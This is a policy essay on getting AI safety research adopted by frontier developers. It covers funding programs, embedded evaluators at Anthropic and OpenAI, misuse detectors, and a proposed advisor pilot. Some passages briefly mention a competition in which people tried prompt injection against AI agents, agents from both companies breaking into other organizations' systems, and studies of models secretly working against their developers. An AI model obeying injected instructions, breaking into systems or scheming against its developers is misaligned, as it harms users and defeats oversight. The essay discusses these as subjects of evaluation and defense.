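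DARPA has a more obvious user in the military. Its GARD program, which began in 2019, paid for defenses against attempts to fool AI systems, for example with altered images, and for tools to test those defenses. In 2024 DARPA was passing the results to the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office. A newer program, AI Quantified, funds research into mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. DARPA's embedded entrepreneurs would be more useful to a team with a product to sell than to one with a published method that a few developers could copy for free.

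| Program | Money | Help besides money | Who might help get results used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Computing, investment, an AISI researcher | The AISI researcher, informally |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million planned | Industrial partners on some work | Programme staff and ARIA's activation partners |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | I-Corps, by separate application | Mostly the researchers themselves |
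| DARPA's AI programs | Varies by program | Embedded entrepreneurs for some teams | Program managers and the commercialization office |

### Two results that reached developers

AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, is probably the clearest success. Researchers use it to give a model a set of tasks, let the model use tools such as a web browser, and score the results. AISI made Inspect open source in May 2024, so anyone could use or change it. Anthropic used Inspect to build Petri, a tool in which one AI model looks for bad behavior in another. It released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to test its own models before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had replaced its own testing software with Inspect by January 2026.

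Inspect avoided most of the detector's problems. It doesn't need access to a model's internals, and developers can run it without changing anything their customers use. AISI also needed the software for its own work, so it had engineers to fix and improve it, which a university group with a three-year grant can rarely offer.

The second result came from a competition that AISI ran in early 2025 with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules by hiding instructions in the text the agents read. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and Gray Swan turned the most effective attempts into a standard test. In November 2025, Anthropic reported results on that test in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Several developers had helped sponsor the competition, so they were interested before there was a result to promote.

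Both results are tests, which developers can adopt more easily than a new training method. They also came from AISI's own staff and a company it worked with. A mathematician with an Alignment Project grant has neither AISI's engineers nor its regular contact with developers, so these successes are weak evidence that developers would adopt the mathematician's work.

### ARIA drops its plan for a new AI system

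ARIA began Safeguarded AI with a more ambitious aim, to develop AI systems that could prove mathematically, within a stated model of the world, that their proposed actions were safe. The programme's Technical Area 1 would build the mathematical tools, Technical Area 2 would develop AI that could use them, and a third area would try the approach on real problems.

ARIA paid a handful of teams to develop full proposals for Technical Area 2. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) then offered an £18 million grant, about 30 percent of the programme's budget, to one organization that would host all of this work. Applications closed on October 1, 2025. On November 28, ARIA announced that it would no longer invest in specialized AI systems to use its tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists Technical Area 2 as canceled.

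ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the speed of progress at the frontier developers. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that building a specialized one made less sense. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* cites a later experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program without human help, a job that would take an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

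The planned system was never built, so no developer turned it down, and a better route to market wouldn't have saved it. Someone in regular contact with frontier developers might have warned ARIA before it asked teams for proposals, although developers keep their next models secret and can misjudge their own progress too. AI research funders also have less time than ARPA-E, whose teams can usually assume power plants will work in much the same way three years later.

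ARIA now puts the money into a broader set of mathematical tools and into cybersecurity. It still hopes the tools will become "a foundational component for the next generation of AI", but its revised thesis also names users outside the AI industry, such as organizations that balance energy grids, manage supply chains or design clinical trials. One team is already working with industrial partners on delivering drugs on time. There are many such users and they have budgets for software, so ordinary commercialization help would be more useful to this version of the programme, though that help would do less to get safety methods into frontier models.

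### Outside evaluators move in

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised more access to one group of outsiders, independent evaluators. After AI agents from both companies had broken into other organizations' systems, Anthropic committed to having evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access." Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

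Anthropic first named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

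The companies and evaluators also disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

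On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. The team can use Anthropic's computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic can't veto its reports, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

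OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | The first phase covers only that run |
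| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI decides which staff it can freely talk to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

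OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff don't have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

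Better access doesn't always mean the public learns much more. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An Anthropic co-founder said the company wanted to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing competitors how to go faster. He also said this project had begun well before the September commitment and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

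### Judging a company and helping it adopt something

An evaluator checks whether a developer's models and safeguards are as safe as the developer claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review is useful even if Anthropic changes nothing, because outsiders can now compare the company's judgment with METR's.

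A transition advisor would help a developer decide whether to use an outside research result. The advisor would succeed if a good method came into regular use, or if everyone stopped spending time on a bad one. The job requires the developer's goodwill and may require keeping the developer's technical problems confidential, whereas an evaluator has to be willing to lose that goodwill by publishing bad news.

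The same people shouldn't do both jobs at the same company. If METR helped OpenAI install the false-claim detector and later assessed OpenAI's monitoring, it would be judging its own work. It might also soften a report to keep a promising trial going.

The two jobs could still help each other, because evaluators find out where existing safeguards fail and outside researchers need to know this. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. But its own staff will usually make those fixes, and the details may never reach a university. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public version will leave out any results on internal-only models.

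Goodfire's work comes closest to transition. It will bring its own tools for examining a model's internals into OpenAI's training runs, and OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A company that valuable can get its tools into a developer without a public advisor. The team with the detector probably can't, and Goodfire has no particular reason to bring the team's work along with its own.

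### How large the gap might be

These cases make a transition gap plausible, but they don't show how many good methods go unused. Inspect gained users without a T2M advisor, and other useful research may do the same. Many methods also shouldn't be adopted, because they stop working on larger models or aren't worth the expense.

The terms evaluators work under are some evidence that access is an obstacle. OpenAI had publicly promised deep access and chose these organizations itself, yet it still limits which models some of them can study and whom they can talk to. A university team with no such promise should expect less access. But a researcher may only want an employee to run free software and report whether it helped, and developers might agree to that much more readily than to evaluators' requests to see their most sensitive records.

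AISI could measure the gap directly with its first 60 grants. Two years after each project ends, it could ask the team whether any developer had tried or adopted its method. It should put the same question to the developers' safety staff, since they may have used the work without telling anyone. For each unused method, AISI could record the main reason:

- nobody at a developer knew about it
- the team couldn't get access to a suitable model or enough computing power
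- a developer was interested but had no engineers to spare
- a developer tried it and it didn't work well enough

An advisor could help a lot with the first reason and somewhat with the next two. If the fourth turned out to be the most common, the money would be better spent testing methods on larger models earlier.

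## An embedded transition advisor for AI safety projects: design and objections

A public funder of AI safety research could hire a few advisors to do for its grantees roughly what T2M advisors do for energy teams. Each advisor would follow about 15 projects, find out who might use each result, and work out what would stop them from using it. The funder should employ the advisors itself, because the few frontier developers, like the jet-engine manufacturers, can't deal with a representative from every research team.

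Others have proposed parts of this. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, suggested a consortium led by DARPA and NSF in which AI companies would contribute model access and computing credits. In return, they would get publicly funded researchers working on their deployment problems, early access to the results, and a share of the intellectual property. DARPA and NSF have since set up AI Forge, which has a similar structure. According to DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), the program offers university teams access to frontier-scale models and computing power for research on understanding AI systems, controlling them, and defending them against attack.

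The design below borrows Kraprayoon's exchange and AI Forge's short projects. The advisors, the adoption plan and the pilot are a sketch based on ARPA-E's practice and don't describe an existing program.

### Translating the advisor's job

| What ARPA-E's advisors help with | The equivalent for an AI safety grant |
|---|---|
| Interviews with possible customers | Talks with developers' safety, engineering and product staff |
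| Techno-economic analysis | An estimate of computing cost, delay, false alarms and lost usefulness |
| The T2M plan | An adoption plan with a named first user |
| Commercial milestones | Dated tests that the first user says would persuade it |
| Patents and licenses | A license that lets every developer use the method |
| Supply chains and manufacturing | Engineers to install the method and keep it working |
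| Introductions to investors | Mostly no equivalent |

The interviews matter because researchers can easily misjudge how people will use their work. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and found a gap between the benchmarks' intended purpose and their usefulness for evaluating systems already in use. Five interviews is a small sample, but these people had little reason to criticize their own work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of about five years of research, similarly found that company staff lacked tools suited to their daily work.

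A team should talk to at least three people at a developer: a safety researcher, an engineer who would have to install the method, and whoever handles complaints when a safeguard blocks a legitimate customer. It should ask what they use now, what that costs, and why they dropped the last thing they tried. The advisor arranges these meetings and notices when several teams want to ask the same engineer the same question.

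An advisor who knows several developers can also tell a team that a problem is common without revealing which developers have it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside auditors can similarly spread good practice among the companies they work with. An advisor would need clear confidentiality rules, because developers won't discuss their weaknesses with someone who might repeat them to a competitor.

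The cost estimate replaces the energy team's calculation of what a buyer would pay. It should cover how much extra computing a method needs, how long it makes users wait, how often it raises a false alarm, and how much less useful it makes the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* shows how much these numbers can change. Anthropic's first version of these safeguards, which block dangerous content, added 23.7 percent to computing costs and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless queries. The new version adds about 1 percent to computing costs and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless queries. These reductions are a large part of the reason to prefer the new version, and comparing only how many attacks each version stopped would leave them out.

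The adoption plan should name a particular team at a particular organization, such as the group at one developer that reviews suspected misuse. "Frontier labs" is too vague, for the same reason that "commercial partners" is too vague in a T2M plan. The plan should also set out:

- the test result that would persuade the first user to try the method
- the model access and data the researchers need for that test
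- who would maintain the method after the grant ends
- another possible user, in case the first one loses interest
- the result that would make the researchers stop

A two-page draft would be enough in the third month. For a new test, a government evaluator might be a better first user than a company.

Several of ARPA-E's functions don't carry over to AI safety. A safety team rarely needs a factory, a sales price or a venture capitalist, so follow-on funding would be a poor measure of success. Patents are the clearest difference. ARPA-E expects its SCALEUP advisors to help teams maximize the value of their intellectual property, and SCALEUP applicants need exclusive rights. But a safety method does more good if every developer can use it. AI Forge projects should therefore use permissive open-source licenses, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.

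### A detector that needs 417 reviewers

Suppose a university team has built a detector that flags dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and wants to persuade a developer to use it. The developer's model handles 100 million conversations a day, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of those conversations, or 100,000 a day. If each takes a person two minutes to review, the developer needs about 3,300 hours of work a day, or about 417 people working eight-hour days. Covering weekends as well would take nearly 600 employees.

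The advisor arranges a call with the developer's misuse team, which says it could fund ten reviewers a day. They could check 2,400 conversations between them, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0024 percent. In general:

*highest false-alarm rate = reviewers × minutes each works per day ÷ (minutes per review × conversations per day)*

This changes the team's plan for its second year, which was to raise the share of dangerous requests it catches from 90 to 95 percent. The team now needs to cut false alarms by a factor of about 42, even if that means catching somewhat fewer dangerous requests. This is the minimum-performance question that Monteiro and colleagues put to energy teams. By the earlier 3/*n* rule, the team also has to plan a test with at least 125,000 harmless conversations.

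The developer could also use the detector differently. Each row in the table changes the original assumptions only as stated.

| Assumption | Highest workable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.0024% |
| Each review takes five minutes | 0.00096% |
| The developer funds 50 reviewers | 0.012% |
| The detector covers only 5 million conversations a day | 0.048% |
| A larger AI model checks each flag and clears 95% of the false alarms | 0.048% |
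| Smaller coverage and the larger model together | 0.96% |

In the last case, the detector is already good enough. It would raise 5,000 false alarms a day, the larger model would clear all but 250, and roughly one person could review those. So before spending a year on a better detector, the team should look for a smaller first use, such as a service for laboratories where dangerous requests would do the most harm. This is the AI version of finding a first market. But people with bad intentions could use the services the detector doesn't cover, and the larger model will wrongly clear some dangerous requests.

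Developers have built systems along these lines. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small program that reads the numbers inside a model as it works, which adds little computation because the model produces those numbers anyway. The researchers relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases, about 8 percent, to a larger model. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margin was uncertain.

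Anthropic also uses a lightweight probe to screen all traffic and a stronger classifier to check what the probe flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on that system, reports that this uses one-fortieth of the computing that the team's baseline classifier needs.

Anthropic's 0.05 percent refusal rate is about 20 times the false-alarm limit in the example. At 100 million conversations a day, it would mean 50,000 wrongful refusals. Anthropic can accept such a rate because its system refuses automatically, without a person checking each case. So the university team can't know what false-alarm rate to aim for until it asks what the developer would do with a flag.

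The right false-alarm rate can differ just as much between two users of the same detector. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector for malicious software packages that its developers adjusted for two settings. For PyPI, a public software library with a huge number of packages, they set the rate at 0.1 percent. For a company that uses far fewer packages, they set it at 10 percent to catch more attacks. Both settings produced only one or two false alarms a day.

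The Gemini work also shows what a university team might miss without access to a developer. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training them on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. Many harmful requests looked like ordinary questions from people defending their own computers. Kramár and colleagues could test for false alarms on real user traffic, with personal information removed, while a university team would have had to guess what that traffic looked like.

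However, Google DeepMind and Anthropic developed these systems themselves, which weakens the case for an advisor in this field. The simplest kind of probe comes from a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, so a published idea evidently can reach commercial models without transition staff, though this one took years. An advisor might help most by finding out in the second month that the developer already has a better detector, so that the team could work on something else.

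### A second award for testing at full scale

Even if the detector does well in the university's tests, the team still needs to try it on a current commercial model. An ordinary grant may not cover that, so the funder could offer a second award modeled on SCALEUP. Greg Rieker of LongPath told St. John that his company's award would let it "get out there in a wide area" and prove its claims. A safety team needs a similar opportunity, with live traffic instead of an oil field as the testing ground.

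To qualify, a team would need a method from an earlier publicly funded project, code that outsiders can run, and an adoption estimate close to what a user could accept. Another team could apply if the inventors had moved on. Universities should be able to lead, unlike in SCALEUP, because nobody has to start a company or raise private money. The award would last 12 months, and an illustrative budget might look like this:

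| What the award buys | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two engineers who have worked on large commercial systems | $800,000 |
| Computing power and model access | $600,000 |
| Independent replication | $300,000 |
| The original researchers' time | $200,000 |
| Maintenance for a year after the trial | $100,000 |
| Total | $2 million |

AI Forge is a useful precedent for both the budget and the length. Its projects also last 12 months, and GovSignals reports a first-cycle cap of $1.5 million, plus computing credits. Without computing, the budget above is $1.4 million. Even the full $2 million is well below SCALEUP's $5 million minimum, because testing software doesn't require a production line.

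The replication should come before the developer's trial. The funder would choose a separate team to run the method on a different model, using test data the inventors had never seen. If the detector worked only on the inventors' own data, the funder and the developer would find out before the developer spent time on it. The funder would also save most of the award by ending the project at that point.

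The developer would have to sign a commitment to provide:

- access to a current model, including its internal workings if the method needs them
- a named engineer for about one day a week
- a trial of at least four weeks on real traffic, in which the method runs silently and doesn't affect users
- a written decision within 60 days of the trial, with a reason the funder can publish

Both sides would set the pass marks before the trial started. To protect users' privacy, the detector would run on the developer's computers and the researchers would see only the totals.

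The developer wouldn't have to promise to adopt a method that passed. Few developers would sign such a promise, and those that did might choose only methods they had already decided to use. Requiring developers to publish their reason for not adopting a method would put less pressure on them, but it would make it harder to host a trial for the publicity and then quietly drop the method.

A developer might also use the award to get public money for work it would have paid for anyway, like the battery company in the SCALEUP example. The funder should ask what the developer would do without the award, and should publish the resulting code under an open license so that competitors can use it too. Sharing the code makes hosting a trial less attractive, but the host would still get a version that works with its own model several months before anyone else.

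### No revenue, few buyers and fast-changing models

A power company buys a better cooler because it saves money, but many safety methods only add to a developer's costs. Others have commercial value. Kraprayoon argues that AI companies need better security to sell to businesses and regulated industries, and a safeguard that refuses fewer harmless requests makes customers happier. An advisor can help a team find and measure such benefits.

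For methods without them, the objection largely holds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, notes that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. It concludes that better methods aren't enough without stronger incentives and accountability. An advisor can make a method cheaper to adopt but can't make an unwilling company want it. Such a method is in much the same position as the carbon capture company in the SCALEUP example. The advisor's records could still help lawmakers by showing which proven methods developers had turned down and what those methods would have cost.

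The small number of developers creates another problem, because any of them can refuse a trial or demand control over the results. The funder has more bargaining power than a single professor. It could negotiate one agreement on access, confidentiality and publication for all its projects, and offer every developer the same terms. It also needs only one developer to agree. If each of five developers had an independent 20 percent chance of accepting a trial, the chance that at least one accepted would be 67 percent. In practice, the chance would be lower because developers often have the same reasons to refuse.

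If they all refused, the team could still test its method on models that anyone can download, or work with a government evaluator. These are reasonable substitutes for many kinds of research, but they wouldn't help much with the false-alarm problem, because the team would still lack real traffic from a commercial service.

Developers also replace their models too quickly for a three-year plan. ARIA had to cancel a major part of Safeguarded AI for roughly this reason. The adoption plan should therefore be short, and the team and advisor should revise it every six months. DARPA plans to update its AI Forge research challenges on the same schedule, and GovSignals expects a new call for proposals about as often.

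Choosing targets that will outlast a particular model also helps. A limit of ten reviewers or 1 percent more computing will probably still be useful when the next model comes out, even though the detector will need retraining. Mathematical research that takes five years to produce anything doesn't fit this system, and the funder shouldn't force it to. Those researchers could skip the adoption plan until they have something to test.

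### Who sets the research agenda

The risk that advisors steer research toward what companies already want is harder to address. An advisor who talks to developers every week will hear a lot about cheaper filters and faster tests, but developers have less reason to ask for research that might show a profitable product is unsafe. Kraprayoon's consortium would attract companies partly by giving them researchers to work on their deployment problems, which is a good incentive but could also make the steering worse.

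The best protection is to keep advisors out of choosing projects. They should have less say in designing programs than ARPA-E's advisors do. Advisors could publish what they learn about developers' computing and staffing limits for applicants to use, but reviewers shouldn't score proposals on whether a developer likes them. The funder could also reserve perhaps half its money for research that needs no adoption plan.

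AI Forge shows that a funder can consult companies without paying only for what they would buy. Eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies met at a workshop in January 2026 and settled on the program's research challenges together. DARPA says private industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. But the military is steering the research, so the program isn't neutral. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page also presents it only as a hypothesis that such research will speed up adoption.

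### Public pay and private experience

A good advisor would need to have worked on safety or deployment at a frontier developer, or somewhere very similar. People with that experience can earn far more than a government normally pays. ARPA-E's pay cap causes a milder version of the same problem.

The funder could borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, as ARPA-E does, or have an outside organization employ them, as ARIA does. The funder could also afford higher pay because each advisor would cover many projects. An advisor who cost $650,000 a year, twice the earlier estimate for ARPA-E, and covered 15 projects would cost about $43,000 per project per year. That is a modest addition to a large grant but a lot for a small one, so the funder could leave out its smallest projects or give them only a few hours of help.

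Someone who has spent five years installing safeguards and dealing with the complaints may be a better advisor than a famous researcher, and is probably easier to hire.

Money doesn't solve the conflict of interest, though. A former employee of a developer may own its shares or hope to return. The funder could require advisors to sell any shares in AI developers and to let a colleague handle their former employer for the first year or two. Because there are only a handful of developers, the second rule would take away an advisor's best contacts when they were most useful. It is still worth having, because other developers won't share their problems with someone they regard as close to a competitor.

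### Results that developers shouldn't control

Some research shouldn't go to a developer first, or at all. If a team finds that a widely used safeguard fails, customers and regulators may need to know even if the developer would rather they didn't, so the advisor should have no power over publication. When publishing immediately would help attackers, the team could give the developer a fixed time, such as 90 days, to fix the problem, and then publish whether or not it has been fixed.

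Other results have a larger audience than frontier developers. *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, an online essay, argues that every organization that adopts AI needs someone responsible for its safety. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) finds that much existing safety research doesn't reach companies that build software on other people's models. These companies far outnumber frontier developers, so ordinary T2M methods should work better for them. A team could interview 30 possible users, choose a first market, and perhaps start a company to sell the method. An advisor whose contacts were all at frontier developers might overlook this option, which is a good reason for the adoption plan to require an alternative user.

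### A two-year pilot

The evidence that advice helps energy teams is weak, largely because ARPA-E gave every team an advisor, which left no teams without one for comparison. An AI safety funder could avoid that mistake by assigning advisors by lottery from the start.

Suppose it has 60 new projects that might produce something usable, the same number that AISI funded in its first round. It draws lots to give 30 of them an advisor, keeping the mix of research topics and grant sizes similar in both groups. The other 30 get the usual support and the same written guidance on dealing with developers. Two advisors would be enough, with 15 projects each. At $650,000 a year per advisor, they would cost $2.6 million over two years.

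The main measure would be the number of projects whose method a developer or government evaluator tried within 24 months, using its own staff and a current model. A trial isn't the same as regular use, but regular use would probably be too rare to compare after two years. Someone who doesn't know which projects had advisors should check the results with the developers and evaluators, because research teams may count a friendly email as a trial.

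The funder should announce in advance what would count as failure. One reasonable rule is that the pilot fails unless projects with advisors get at least five more trials than projects without them. The table shows how often the pilot would pass under this rule if 10 percent of projects without an advisor normally got a trial.

| True share of advised projects that get a trial | Chance that the pilot passes |
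|---|---|
| 10% (the advisor has no effect) | 3% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 30% | 69% |
| 40% | 92% |

The pilot would therefore rarely pass by luck, but it could easily miss a modest benefit, which is acceptable for a first test. Because there are so few possible users, an advisor who knows them personally should have a large effect on something as basic as getting a trial. Five extra trials would cost $520,000 each in advisors' pay and expenses, so a much smaller effect would be hard to justify.

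The funder should check again after 36 months. If no method from the advised group is in regular use by then, the pilot should count as a failure even if it produced many trials, because developers might have agreed to the trials out of politeness.

Second awards could spoil the comparison if only the teams with advisors got them, because nobody could separate the effect of the advice from that of the money. Both groups should be able to apply on the same terms, and the people who choose the winners shouldn't know which teams have an advisor.

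The lottery could also give a misleading result if developers have time for only a few outside trials. Suppose they would run six over the two years whatever happened, normally three from each group. If advisors got their own teams to the front of the line, the count might become six to none, and the pilot would pass although developers had tried no more safety research than before. The funder should therefore ask participating developers how many outside methods they tried in the two years before the pilot and how many during it. If the total didn't rise, the advisors only changed whose work got tested, and the funder should not count that as a success unless the methods they brought forward were clearly better.
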